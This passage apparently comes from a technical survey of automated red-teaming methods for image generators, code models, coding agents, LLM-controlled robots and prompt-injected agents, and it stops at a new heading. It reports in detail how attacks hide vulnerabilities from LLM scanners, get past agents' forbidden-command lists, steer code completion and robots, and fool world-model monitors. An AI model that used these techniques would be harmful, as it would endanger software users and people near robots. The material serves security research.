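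GPT-Neo was an easy target by current standards. It is a small model from 2021 that was not trained to refuse requests, and an attack only had to make it produce toxic text, not give useful help with a forbidden task. The experiment shows that the loop works for text as well as images when the scorer and examples suit the type of output, but it does not show that the loop would break a modern chatbot.

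FLIRT also shows that a prompt filter can make the search much harder. Without a reward for harmless-looking prompts, 83% of its prompts for Stable Diffusion were toxic and it succeeded 93% of the time. When Mehrabi and colleagues added that reward, only 7% of the prompts were toxic, but the success rate fell to 54%. The success rate of a loop tuned on a generator without a prompt filter would therefore overstate how well the loop would do against a generator with one.

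### Generators with a language model in front

Many current products put a language model between the user and the image generator. This model can refuse a request in words or quietly rewrite it into something harmless. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) distinguishes refusing, blocking and sanitising, and argues that earlier searches fail to use this information because they treat every failure alike. A refusal suggests changing the request's apparent purpose, while a sanitised picture means that the request was accepted but its harmful content was removed before generation. A scorer that only looks for refusals would wrongly count the sanitised picture as a successful attack.

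*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) points out that a text-only attacking agent can't detect when a harmless-looking prompt produces a harmful picture. The paper's attacker examines both the prompt and the picture.

In *Beyond Visual Safety* (2026), two text-only attacks on image generation through GPT-5 succeeded 1.8% and 3.6% of the time, while the paper's own attack, which combines text with an input image, succeeded 98.2% of the time. The better text attack therefore recovered at most 0.04 of the combined attack's gain. On a Gemini model, that text attack succeeded 55.0% of the time and the combined attack 95.5%, so the share was at most 0.58. The paper tested only two text attacks, so a stronger text search might do much better on GPT-5, as FlipAttack did on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the earlier comparison of text and image attacks.

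Some systems let a language model plan how to use a series of image-editing tools. *OrchJail* (2026) tested three such agents, and plain harmful requests never succeeded. Prompts written with knowledge of the tools succeeded 5% to 7% of the time before any search began. Knowing which tools these agents can combine gives an attacker a starting point that ordinary image prompts don't provide.

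## Code models and code agents

An attacker has less freedom to edit a program than to reword an image prompt. Rewording a prompt may lose some of the picture's content, but a compiler rejects most random edits to a program, and many of the edits it accepts change what the program does. To get a security hole past a model that checks code, an attacker has to alter the program while keeping the hole and everything else working.

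Renaming variables meets this condition. Variable names don't affect how a program runs, but models learn from them because programmers usually choose meaningful ones. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) adds that renaming a variable changes the program's text everywhere the variable appears, so a single edit can have a large effect on the model.

### A renaming search, step by step

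Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, introduced an early attack of this kind called ALERT. It needs only the classifier's label and its confidence in that label, and works as follows:

1. A language model trained on code suggests 60 names that would fit each place where a variable occurs. ALERT keeps the 30 closest in meaning to the original name.
2. ALERT blanks out each occurrence of the variable in turn, notes how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, and adds up the falls. The total is the variable's importance.
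3. Starting with the most important variable, it tries each candidate name, replacing every occurrence, and queries the classifier with each version.
4. If a version changes the label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise ALERT keeps the version with the lowest confidence and moves on to the next variable.
5. If it runs out of variables, an evolutionary search tries combinations of names.

Suppose a classifier is 80% confident that a function is vulnerable, and a variable occurs twice in it. If blanking out only the first occurrence lowers the confidence to 74% and blanking out only the second lowers it to 71%, the variable's importance is 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15.

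The ranking comes from BERT-Attack, which blanks out words in an ordinary sentence to find the ones a classifier relies on. Adding up the occurrences is specific to code, because a text attack can change one word and leave its repetitions alone.

Yang and colleagues used ALERT, which renames variables, to attack classifiers built on two code models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. ALERT changed 54% and 77%, respectively, of correct predictions about whether a function was vulnerable, but only 28% and 8% of those about whether two functions did the same thing. An older method that chooses at random from the same variables and candidate names changed 36% and 55% on the vulnerability task. The vulnerability classifiers were right only 64% of the time before any attack, so many of their predictions were probably easy to overturn.

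### Text attacks on code

Jha and Reddy (2022) tested method transfer directly in *CodeAttack* by running two text attacks, BERT-Attack and TextFooler, on models that translate, repair or summarise code. Their own attack, CodeAttack, is specialised for code and replaces a token only with another of the same type, such as a variable with a variable. An attack succeeded if it lowered the quality of the output by a set amount, so the success rate without an attack is zero.

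Across nine task-model combinations, BERT-Attack's recovered share ranged from 0.64 to 0.97, and TextFooler's from 0.32 to 0.82. BERT-Attack used 3 to 11 times as many queries as CodeAttack.

These shares overstate how well the text attacks work, because the success rates include programs that no longer work. In one example, TextFooler replaced the keyword "public" with "audiences". Human reviewers judged only 60% to 76% of CodeAttack's programs syntactically valid, depending on the language, and a smaller share of the text attacks' programs. A harness that compiled each candidate would have rejected many of all three methods' successes.

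### Hiding vulnerabilities from language models

Some companies now use large language models to scan new code before merging it. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, attacked such scanners with GCG, the gradient-based text attack. Appending a GCG suffix in the usual way breaks the program, so they restricted the string to variable names, comments, inactive compiler directives and a branch that never runs, using only characters that are valid in each place.

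The search maximised

log p("benign") − log p("vulnerable"),

averaged over ten functions. This suits GCG well, since the attacker wants one known word as output. Sun and colleagues then inserted the finished strings into 5,000 vulnerable functions written in C or C++:

| Scanner | Flagged before the attack | Hidden by strings from another model | Hidden by strings optimised on the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
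| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| CodeAstra | 69% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99% | 87.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 87.0% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 44.0% | – |

The last two columns count only functions that the scanner had flagged. A function counts as hidden if any of five versions of the attack worked, so the attacker had five tries. The search still mattered, since random tokens in a comment hid 13% of functions and an optimised string hid 92%. Renaming broke about 9% of the programs on which Sun and colleagues tested compilation, so even this attack did not always meet its constraints. GPT-5-mini held up best, but only against strings made for another model.

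Sun and colleagues kept GCG's search procedure but changed where the string could go and the target output in the loss. The method then worked on most of the scanners.

Current models still rely too much on the names in code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally understood code less well as the names became less informative, and that misleading names often biased their answers towards the wrong meaning. Changing the prompt and training the models further did not remove the problem. Names mattered less when the model could work out the answer from nearby code.

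A scanner that works as an agent may be harder to fool because it can use tools to investigate a program. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for behaviour-preserving changes that hide vulnerabilities from such agents. The search needs a known vulnerability to score its candidates, so it runs on example programs and turns what it finds into rules for new programs.

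### Steering code completion

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler, et al., 2024) introduced INSEC, an attack that makes a completion tool suggest insecure code. The attacker secretly inserts a short comment above the line being completed, for example through a malicious editor plug-in. A random search changes tokens in a pool of 20 comments and keeps the comments that most often lead to insecure code. Each completion is either secure or insecure, but the share of insecure completions over many samples gives the search a graded score.

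Optimising comments directly on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct raised its share of insecure completions from 22% to 73%. Comments optimised on two open models and then transferred to it raised the share to 55% and 59%, which is 0.65 and 0.73 of the gain from direct search.

### RedCodeAgent

Code agents run the programs they write. Most tests of these agents are jailbreaks, in which the attacker must get the agent to agree to a harmful request and then to write code that carries it out.

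*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is an attacker built specifically for this setting. It is itself an agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, and has up to 35 iterations per case. It looks up the three most similar successes in its memory, then either sends a request to the target or calls a tool to improve the request. If the attempt fails, it uses the result to choose its next step.

Four of its five tools are general jailbreak methods: GCG, AdvPrompter, AmpleGCG (a model trained to write suffixes like GCG's) and AutoDAN (an evolutionary search over whole prompts). The fifth, code substitution, uses a language model to rewrite code so that, as with renaming, it looks different but does the same thing. An agent that refuses or blocks a familiar command may run an unfamiliar equivalent. For example, OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source agent that writes, runs and corrects code, has a list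 of forbidden commands, but an equivalent function from another library can get past it.

The main test has 810 execution cases, 30 for each of 27 kinds of risky operation. The target runs its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no real damage, and a script verifies the outcome. For example, if the task was to delete a protected file, the script checks whether the file still exists. The script records a refusal, a failed execution or a success, and RedCodeAgent receives this result with the reason for it.

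Another 160 cases are requests for malware from eight families. Here GPT-4o judges the code without running it and counts incomplete malicious code as a success. Human reviewers agreed with 90.5% of the successes it reported.

These are the results on OpenCodeInterpreter:

| Method | Execution: success | Execution: refused | Malware: success | Malware: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 55.5% | 14.7% | 9.4% | 90.0% |
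| GCG | 54.7% | 12.8% | 35.6% | 61.3% |
| AmpleGCG | 41.1% | 32.6% | 19.4% | 80.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 46.4% | 14.6% | 28.8% | 67.6% |
| AutoDAN | 29.3% | 27.7% | 1.9% | 97.5% |
| FlipAttack | 38.0% | 19.6% | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| RedCodeAgent | 72.5% | 7.5% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

On the same agent, GCG gave no improvement on the execution cases but recovered about half of the specialised attacker's gain on the malware cases. Its recovered share is (54.7 − 55.5) / (72.5 − 55.5), or about −0.05, on the execution cases and (35.6 − 9.4) / (59.1 − 9.4), or 0.53, on the malware cases.

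### The refusal ceiling

The refusal rates explain much of this difference. Chatbot jailbreaks work by preventing refusals, so they can achieve little where the target seldom refuses. Let a₀ be the success rate without an attack and r₀ the refusal rate. Of the requests that the agent accepts, a share a₀ / (1 − r₀) succeeds. If an attack removed every refusal and left this share unchanged, its success rate would be

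a₀ / (1 − r₀).

This refusal ceiling is 55.5/0.853, or about 65%, for execution cases and 9.4/0.10, or about 94%, for malware cases. Preventing refusals could therefore raise the success rate by at most about 10 percentage points on execution cases and 84 on malware cases.

The calculation assumes that the agent would complete the requests it now refuses as often as those it accepts, and that the attack's wording would not interfere with the code. The malware figure is also based on very few cases, since the agent accepted only 16 of the 160 plain requests and completed 15 of them.

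Dividing each method's success rate by its acceptance rate shows whether the assumption holds. On the execution cases, accepted requests succeeded 65% of the time without an attack, 63% with GCG, 40% with AutoDAN and 78% with RedCodeAgent. AutoDAN's prompts seem to have interfered with the task. RedCodeAgent could beat the ceiling because it also made the code more likely to work, or kept trying until the code worked.

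On the malware cases, the same calculation gives 94% without an attack, 92% with GCG and 89% with RedCodeAgent, so RedCodeAgent's advantage over GCG came entirely from fewer refusals. FlipAttack disguises the words of a request. The agent accepted 23% of FlipAttack's malware requests but never produced the requested malware, perhaps because it couldn't work out the disguised text.

Results differed on ReAct, an agent that alternates between written reasoning and actions. It refused 34% of plain malware requests and succeeded on all the others, which puts the ceiling at 100%. But GCG increased refusals to 40% and lowered the success rate from 66% to 59%, for a recovered share of −0.39. A high ceiling leaves a general attack room to improve success, but the attack still has to prevent refusals on that particular agent. RedCodeAgent reduced refusals to 2.5% but succeeded only 82% of the time,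 so the ceiling also overestimated success on the requests that ReAct had refused. On ReAct's execution cases, GCG's recovered share was 0.04.

### The sources of RedCodeAgent's advantage

The comparison with GCG is uneven because RedCodeAgent can call GCG as a tool, gets more attempts and receives their results. When Guo and colleagues gave GCG up to three rounds on the execution cases, its success rate rose to 59.1%, which raises its recovered share to 0.22. The plain requests got no extra tries, so some of this gain may be luck. If a case counts as a success when the plain request or any of the four general methods worked, the success rate is 68.6% and the recovered share is 0.77.

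RedCodeAgent's own results with fewer tools are more informative:

| Version of RedCodeAgent | Success on execution cases |
|---|---|
| GCG as the only tool | 65.7% |
| GCG and code substitution | 70.3% |
| All five tools | 72.5% |

RedCodeAgent beat plain requests by 17 points. About 10 of those points came from GCG combined with feedback, memory and the agent's own rewording, and fewer than 5 came from code substitution. In a separate test with the cases in random order, removing the memory lowered the success rate from 70% to 61%. Most of the advantage therefore came from features that any attacking agent could have, rather than from knowledge of code. Even so, the full version succeeded on 82 cases where the plain request and all the general methods failed.

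Guo and colleagues also tested two commercial assistants with prompts that RedCodeAgent had already produced, so the results measure prompt transfer. The success rate rose from 62.6% to 72.7% on Cursor and from 61.0% to 69.9% on Codeium. All of these targets are old by the standards of coding agents.

### Newer coding agents

*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of risky operations to test newer products, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The attacker presents each operation as a step in routine engineering work, such as a regression test. It rewrites the justification if the agent refuses and the procedure if execution fails. As in the RedCodeAgent tests, success depends on what happened in a sandbox.

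The refusal ceilings here follow from the refusal and success rates for direct requests:

| Agent and form of the request | Refused directly | Success directly | Refusal ceiling | Success with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, code | 17% | 80% | 96% | 97% |
| Codex, description | 14% | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Code, code | 28% | 70% | 97% | 92% |
| Claude Code, description | 34% | 61% | 93% | 87% |

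These agents rarely fail at tasks they accept, so preventing refusals would bring an attacker close to complete success. A general jailbreak could raise the attack success rate more here than on OpenCodeInterpreter's execution cases, provided the agent can still understand the task.

That condition is hard to meet. Ge and colleagues adapted three chatbot jailbreak methods and gave them the same budget as their own attacker. The adapted methods often reduced refusals, but the success rate rose only slightly or unreliably, and for some types of operation it fell. On a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, one method almost eliminated refusals, but the success rate collapsed. Ge and colleagues think the jailbreaks distort the request so much that the agent can no longer carry it out. Stronger agents might handle distorted requests better.

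Disguising the operation as routine work similarly did little to raise the success rate when the attacker got no feedback. On ReAct with GPT-4o, the disguise alone cut refusals from 38% to 8%, but the success rate rose only from 60.4% to 61.1%. With feedback, it reached 93.7%. This agrees with the RedCodeAgent results, where feedback and memory also helped more than the code-specific tool.

The high success rates for direct requests do not always indicate serious harm, because the collection includes fairly ordinary operations, such as listing files, that an agent has little reason to refuse. Each direct request also got only one try, while the attack could refine its prompts over two rounds with up to four variants in each. The paper gives 44.36% as the average refusal rate for requests in code, but its detailed results show that this is the average success rate before the attack, across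 the 12 configurations other than Codex and Claude Code. The attack raised that average to 73.61%.

An attacker can also use the files that a coding agent works on. *Breaking the Code* (2025) tests agents with an empty workspace, one unfinished malicious file, or a larger malicious program that lacks one function, and checks whether the completed code runs. A harness that searches only over chat messages would miss attacks that depend on these files.

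### Names that steer coding agents

Renaming can also make an agent write insecure code for a user who asked for nothing harmful. In *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a Python file, and the victim later asks a coding agent to complete it. The attacker changes only the names of variables, functions and parameters, whereas prompt injection adds instructions. The new names suggest, for example, that some input is already safe to use.

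The attacker's coding agent renames the file in up to ten passes. After each pass, a fresh agent completes the file and two security scanners check the result. The search stops when either scanner finds the intended weakness. The search gets only a yes-or-no signal, but the attacker starts with a naming convention designed for the weakness, so it doesn't have to be found by chance.

Chang and colleagues compared NameTrap with random names and with neutral ones. These are the shares of completions that contained the intended weakness:

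| Coding agent | Neutral names | Random names | NameTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 13.1% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| Codex | 3.9% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Aider | 8.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.3% | 10.4% | 23.4% |

The rate was zero with the original names, so random renaming recovered between 0.21 and 0.57 of NameTrap's gain. But Chang and colleagues had kept only files that produced no weakness in ten completions. A file with a small chance of producing one could easily pass that test, so the true rate without an attack is probably above zero, which would make the recovered shares too high.

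All six agents in this comparison ran on Qwen-3.5-27B, an open model. The rows for Claude Code and Codex therefore describe those products' software running Qwen, and the results might change with Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models. A security reminder in the prompt did not reliably prevent the attack. Seven code analysers found none of the intended weaknesses in the renamed files, which contain no vulnerable code until an agent completes them.

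## Robots controlled by language models

Some robots use a language model as a planner. The model reads an instruction and writes a plan or a few lines of code, which ordinary software turns into movement. Other robots use a model that outputs movements directly. Planners were the easier first target because they read and write text, so a chatbot attack can run on them almost unchanged.

### PAIR and RoboPAIR

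PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses one language model to attack another and a third to judge the results. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt meant to get forbidden content from the target.
2. The target answers.
3. The judge scores the answer from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak).
4. The attacker model reads the prompt, the answer and the score, and writes a new prompt.

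PAIR's loop ends when the score reaches a chosen threshold or the rounds run out. The method needs no gradients. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR jailbroke several chatbots within a few dozen queries, while GCG needed orders of magnitude more. PAIR succeeded on 50% of requests to two GPT models and 73% of those to Gemini, but was less successful against Llama-2 and the Claude models.

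Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, found that PAIR works poorly on robots for two reasons. Its prompts often elicit information, such as a tutorial, instead of the action the attacker wants. When the target model writes code, the code may call functions the robot doesn't have or ignore obstacles around the robot. The output has to run, as it does for code agents. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, call this requirement policy executability.

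RoboPAIR keeps the loop and makes two changes. First, the attacker model's instructions list the robot's functions and give examples of harmful actions, and the judge's instructions tell it to consider whether the answer contains code. Second, another language model, the syntax checker, scores from 1 to 10 whether the answer uses only functions that the robot has. The attacker model receives this score and the judge's score, and the loop stops early only when both reach their thresholds.

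### The 2024 comparison

Robey and colleagues tested both methods on three systems. Dolphins, an Nvidia self-driving model, watches a short video and writes a driving plan. The Jackal is a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner, and the Go2 is a commercial robot dog that takes voice commands and apparently ran on GPT-3.5. Each system faced seven harmful actions, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, with five trials of each. These are the successes out of 35:

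| System | Direct request | PAIR | RoboPAIR | PAIR's recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 | 9 | 35 | 0.13 |
| Jackal | 1 | 5 | 35 | 0.12 |
| Go2 | 3 | 17 | 35 | 0.44 |

With only seven actions, a single action can change a result substantially. All five direct successes on Dolphins came from driving through a stop sign, an action on which PAIR succeeded only twice. Without that action, PAIR's recovered share rises to 7/30, or 0.23. On the Jackal, all five of PAIR's successes came from covert surveillance.

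The Go2 results measure prompt transfer. Robey and colleagues extracted the robot dog's system prompt, ran both searches offline on an OpenAI model with that prompt, and then read the resulting attacks aloud to the dog. When they used GPT-4 for the offline search, PAIR's count fell to 13 and RoboPAIR's stayed at 35.

### Fixed prompts that did almost as well

The same experiment included two methods that do not search. For the in-context method, the researchers made the harmful request, let the robot refuse, and then asked for the movements while describing the situation in less detail. The template method put the harmful request inside a handwritten chatbot jailbreak.

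| System | In-context | Template | In-context share of RoboPAIR's gain | Template share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 35 | 33 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Jackal | 32 | 30 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Go2 | 34 | 31 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Knowing how to phrase the request may have mattered more than search. On Dolphins, RoboPAIR's first prompt usually worked, so later rounds could improve little on it. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks are even needed against robots this easy to mislead. They did not test RoboPAIR with either of its two changes removed, so the results don't show how much the syntax checker contributed.

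PAIR's search adds little on some chatbots too. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) extended PAIR from 3 rounds to 15 on Llama-2-7B and got only two more successes, 11% of the total. A method guided by the target's loss got 37% of its successes after the third round. A refusal gives PAIR's attacker model little information about what to change, and after several refusals the model tends to drift from the original request.

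The strong template results are surprising because Huang and colleagues report that role-play jailbreaks and GCG suffixes often fail on robots, producing plans with logical errors or invented functions. The templates probably worked because the direct requests already described the harmful action in terms of movements the robot could make, so the template only had to prevent a refusal. PAIR rewrote the request and could lose the part that made it executable.

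The in-context results also make it less clear what counts as a jailbreak. Walking forward is an ordinary command, but whether it does harm depends on what the robot is carrying and who is in front of it, so a filter that checks only the latest instruction can't identify harmful cases.

### From forced text to forced movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements, such as a small shift of the gripper. It repeats this with each new image, keeping the same instruction. It produces no written answer for PAIR's judge to score.

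GCG adapts more easily, because some of these models, including the open model OpenVLA, represent movements as tokens. Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, used it to optimise suffixes for OpenVLA, targeting a chosen low-level movement instead of the opening of a harmful answer. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) reports that a suffix added once at the start could sustain the movement over many steps, even as the camera image changed.

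In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) used GCG with a looser goal, moving OpenVLA's action as far as possible from the correct one. The robot then failed 79% of simulated tasks. But a fixed suffix of meaningless code, found without any search, made it fail 82%. Versions of GCG restricted to plausible changes of wording made it fail 40% to 74%.

The main results table in *When Alignment Fails* doesn't include the failure rate without an attack. Puthumanaillam and colleagues measured that rate at about 24% for OpenVLA on the same benchmark, LIBERO, so the attacks probably did cause more failures. But GCG caused no more failures than junk text, which suggests that making this robot fail is too easy to show whether a search method works. Making it do something specific is a better test.

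### Redirecting a whole task

A robot can't complete a task by holding one movement. To put a bowl in the wrong place, it has to reach for the bowl, grasp it, lift it, carry it and let go, and each movement changes the next camera image. Once the robot starts to follow a suffix, its camera images may be quite different from the recorded images used to optimise that suffix.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore score prompts on the situations that those prompts create. The attacker may change only a few characters of the user's instruction and may not name the new goal. The search works as follows:

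1. For each recorded image, the same VLA model shows what it would do under the user's instruction and under a plain instruction for the attacker's task.
2. The harness discards candidate prompts that break the text rules and scores the rest by which of the two actions they resemble more.
3. It runs the best candidates through the whole task in a simulator.
4. It adds the images from those runs to its collection, labels them as in the first step, and searches again.

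The main part of the score is the loss

max(0, dₜ − d_b + μ),

where dₜ is the distance between the candidate's action and the action for the attacker's task, d_b is its distance from the action for the user's task, and μ is a safety margin. Both distances are divided by the distance between those two reference actions. If dₜ = 0.2, d_b = 0.7 and μ = 0.1, the loss is zero. If the two distances are swapped, it is 0.6.

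Early steps matter most. Let εₖ be the difference at step k between the robot's action and one that would lead to the attacker's goal. Puthumanaillam and colleagues prove that after K steps, the robot's state differs from a successful run's by at most

L · Σ αᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵏ εₖ,

where L limits how strongly an action affects the state, and α limits how much an existing difference can grow in one step. If α is 1.1 and the task takes 20 steps, an error in the first step counts about six times as much as one in the last.

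An attack counted as successful only if the final scene matched the attacker's goal and the user's task had failed. Success rates on nine vision-language-action (VLA) models ranged from 83% to 97.5%, with an average of 3.4 changed characters. These rates cover only cases where the robot could do both tasks when given plain instructions. The attack also disrupted tasks on a real robot arm.

Two simple defences reduced the attack's success rate on the model π0.5. Correcting the spelling of the instructions lowered it from 95% to 32%, and replacing each instruction with the nearest known task lowered it to 7%. The attacker had not tuned the prompts against either defence.

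*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) found the same problem with fixed references in another kind of robot controller. When the attack used one reference action chosen in advance, the robot drifted away from the attacker's intended direction over 150 steps. It stayed much closer to that direction when the attack responded to the robot's current state.

### World action models

World action models predict future camera frames as well as movements. Some use the predicted frames to choose their actions, and a safety monitor could inspect the frames before the robot moves.

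Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailWAM*, tested jailbreaks on these models in simulation. In their attack, language models write instructions that describe dangerous movements. To score a candidate, the harness adds up the robot's planned movements, draws the resulting path, and has a small vision-language model classify it as safe, a motion failure or a catastrophic risk. The harness runs only suspicious candidates in the simulator, and people then review the outcomes. These are the human-verified success rates on four world action models:

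| Target | Ordinary task | Chatbot template | JailWAM | Template's recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 1.6% | 4.2% | 84.2% | 0.03 |
| Light-WAM | 1.6% | 11.6% | 71.2% | 0.14 |
| Image-WAM | 1.1% | 10.8% | 70.2% | 0.14 |
| X-WAM | 0.5% | 10.3% | 23.0% | 0.44 |

The low shares don't show that chatbot search methods fail here, because the templates involved no search and contained the ordinary task instead of a dangerous one. On LingBot-VA, 20 random characters worked slightly better than the template (5.2%). A fairer baseline would be a plain request for a dangerous movement, since a model that never learned to refuse might comply.

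JailWAM also counts an attack as successful if the robot gets stuck. When Liu and colleagues reused its prompts on another model, Cosmos-Policy, 46.5% succeeded, but every success was a motion failure. On π0.5, only 5% succeeded.

The scorer classified 91% of test cases correctly from drawings of the path but only 33% from raw movement data, which is no better than chance among three equally common classes. Screening the planned paths of 100 candidates cut simulator runs from 100 to 21 but missed 6 of the 23 unsafe cases, mostly because the robot's behaviour changed as new images arrived.

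Other attacks alter the camera image. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, run a new black-box search each time the robot plans its next movements. Their objective is

D(action) − λ · D(predicted future),

where each D measures the change from the model's output without an attack. A larger λ keeps the predicted future closer to normal, which might fool a monitor. With λ at zero, task success on LIBERO fell from 96.5% to 43.1% on one model and from 98.1% to 61.5% on another. On the second model, random noise of the same strength lowered it to 71.0%, which is 0.74 of the attack's effect.

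Trying to keep the predicted future normal weakened the attack only slightly on that second model, where the robot's success rate rose to just 63.0%. But in a comparison of the two objectives, it reduced the change in the predicted future by only 7%, so the attack may still have been visible.

*SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimises one image perturbation in advance and adds it to every frame to push the robot's movement in a chosen direction. The attack lowered the success rate of three models in LIBERO to 0%. BadWAM hardly moved the robot in the chosen direction at the same perturbation strength, which was about half of what Li and colleagues had used. The comparison is uneven, however, because SteerTrace had white-box access and BadWAM has no target direction.

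SteerTrace can also change the robot's movement while keeping the model's predicted video frames nearly the same. In 200 such tests on one model, the robot's hand ended up 13 cm from where it would otherwise have been, but the predicted frames showed only 14% of the real change in the scene. A monitor that checked only those frames could miss the attack. However, SteerTrace controls only a direction of movement, whereas the redirected VLA models completed a different task.

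*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes an attack with two further objectives that involve time. One pushes the model's internal state away from its normal course. The other increases the difference between the state the model infers from the current image and the state it had predicted.

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail does not need such objectives. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) optimised a small image patch to distort the output of a public image encoder, using six frames and no access to the rest of the model. The patch reduced a world action model's success on LIBERO from 97.7% to 0%. The attack exploits a component that the attacker can copy, as Ring-A-Bell did with a text encoder.

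Patches already made for VLA models worked poorly against the same world action model. Task success was still about 76% with each of two such patches, compared with 81% with a random patch. Lu and colleagues didn't rerun the older search methods on this model, so the result shows only a failure of prompt transfer.

### What survived the move to robots

The ways of proposing candidates transferred to robots better than other parts of the search methods. RoboPAIR keeps PAIR's loop of rewriting prompts based on feedback, and JailWAM still uses language models to write the attacks. Puthumanaillam and colleagues took their candidates from GCG and older text attacks, then mutated the best ones. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies the existing idea of keeping a varied collection of candidates to the robot's surroundings.

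To adapt search methods to robots, researchers mostly rebuilt the scorer. RoboPAIR checks whether a plan can run, JailWAM judges the path of the movement, and the redirection attack checks where objects end up. The redirection attack also had to collect new images during the search, because the robot's actions determine what it sees next. The attack's main results don't include GCG with the older single-movement goal, so they show that the rebuilt method works but not how much the rebuilding contributed to its success.

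## Prompt injection and attackers trained on many environments

An agent that reads email or browses the web works in many steps, like the robots just described, and each step changes what it reads next. In a prompt injection, an attacker has written some of the text the agent reads but can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the agent's earlier actions. Since the request is harmless, the agent has no reason to refuse it, so a method that works by preventing refusals doesn't help the attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants, such as forwarding a private document, perhaps after dozens of steps.

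*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies two yes-or-no checks to the full record of a run, one for whether the agent carried out the attacker's task and one for whether it finished the user's. A chatbot can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that stops whenever it reads something suspicious leaves the user's work undone, so it can be useless despite a very low attack success rate.

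Both checks come at the end of a run, so each attempt takes a full run and gives the search little feedback. Gradient search can force a model to output an exact phrase, as in *Claudini*, but it doesn't directly apply when the agent calls tools between reading the injection and acting on it. Most attacks on agents therefore use a language model to write the injections, and the strongest use one trained for the task.

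### One training procedure, a grader for each goal

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether one method of training attackers could work for both prompt injections and jailbreaks (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They trained models about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo.

A moderation model can score jailbreaks because it can rate any text for harm, but there is no ready-made scorer for prompt injections, whose success depends on where an instruction came from. An answer in French, for example, is correct if the user asked for French but a failure if the instruction came from a web page. Beutel and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo write thousands of attacker goals, each with its own yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer urges daily exercise. A language model then answers that question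 about the target's response, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the success score.

The full reward multiplies four terms:

R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

The example is a simple, usually ineffective attack for the same goal. Rewarding the attacker for staying close to it stops the attacker from using one prompt for every goal. This similarity term applies to the first attempt on a goal, and the difference term applies to later attempts. Because the terms are multiplied together, an attack that fails gets almost no reward, however original it is. In the "style" version of the method, the difference term ignores the part of each attack that describes its goal, so only a change of tactics counts as new.

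These are the averages over ten attempts per goal. Style diversity is higher when the attacks use more varied tactics:

| Method | Injection success | Injection style diversity | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with an example | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | – | – | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven method | – | – | 69% | 0.21 |
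| Generated graders, one attempt at a time | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Generated graders, several attempts | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
| Same, with style reward | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

Jailbreaks and prompt injection used the same training procedure but needed different scorers. The two older methods have no injection results because they need a single reward that fits every case. For jailbreaks, the reward averaged the scores from the goal's own grader and the moderation model, and the attackers mostly learned to raise the moderation score rather than achieve the goal. By the goals' own graders, the one-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time and the versions with several attempts succeeded 3% of the time.

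The injection results also measure how well trained attackers transfer. Beutel and colleagues trained the attackers on web pages, then tested them with new goals and with injections placed in the output of function calls. The attackers still did far better than the untrained model. Beutel and colleagues didn't train an attacker on function calls for comparison, so it is unknown what share of such an attacker's performance the transferred attackers achieved. The goals were mild, such as adding a link or a phrase to an answer, and none required the agent to take a harmful action.

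### An attacker for one browser

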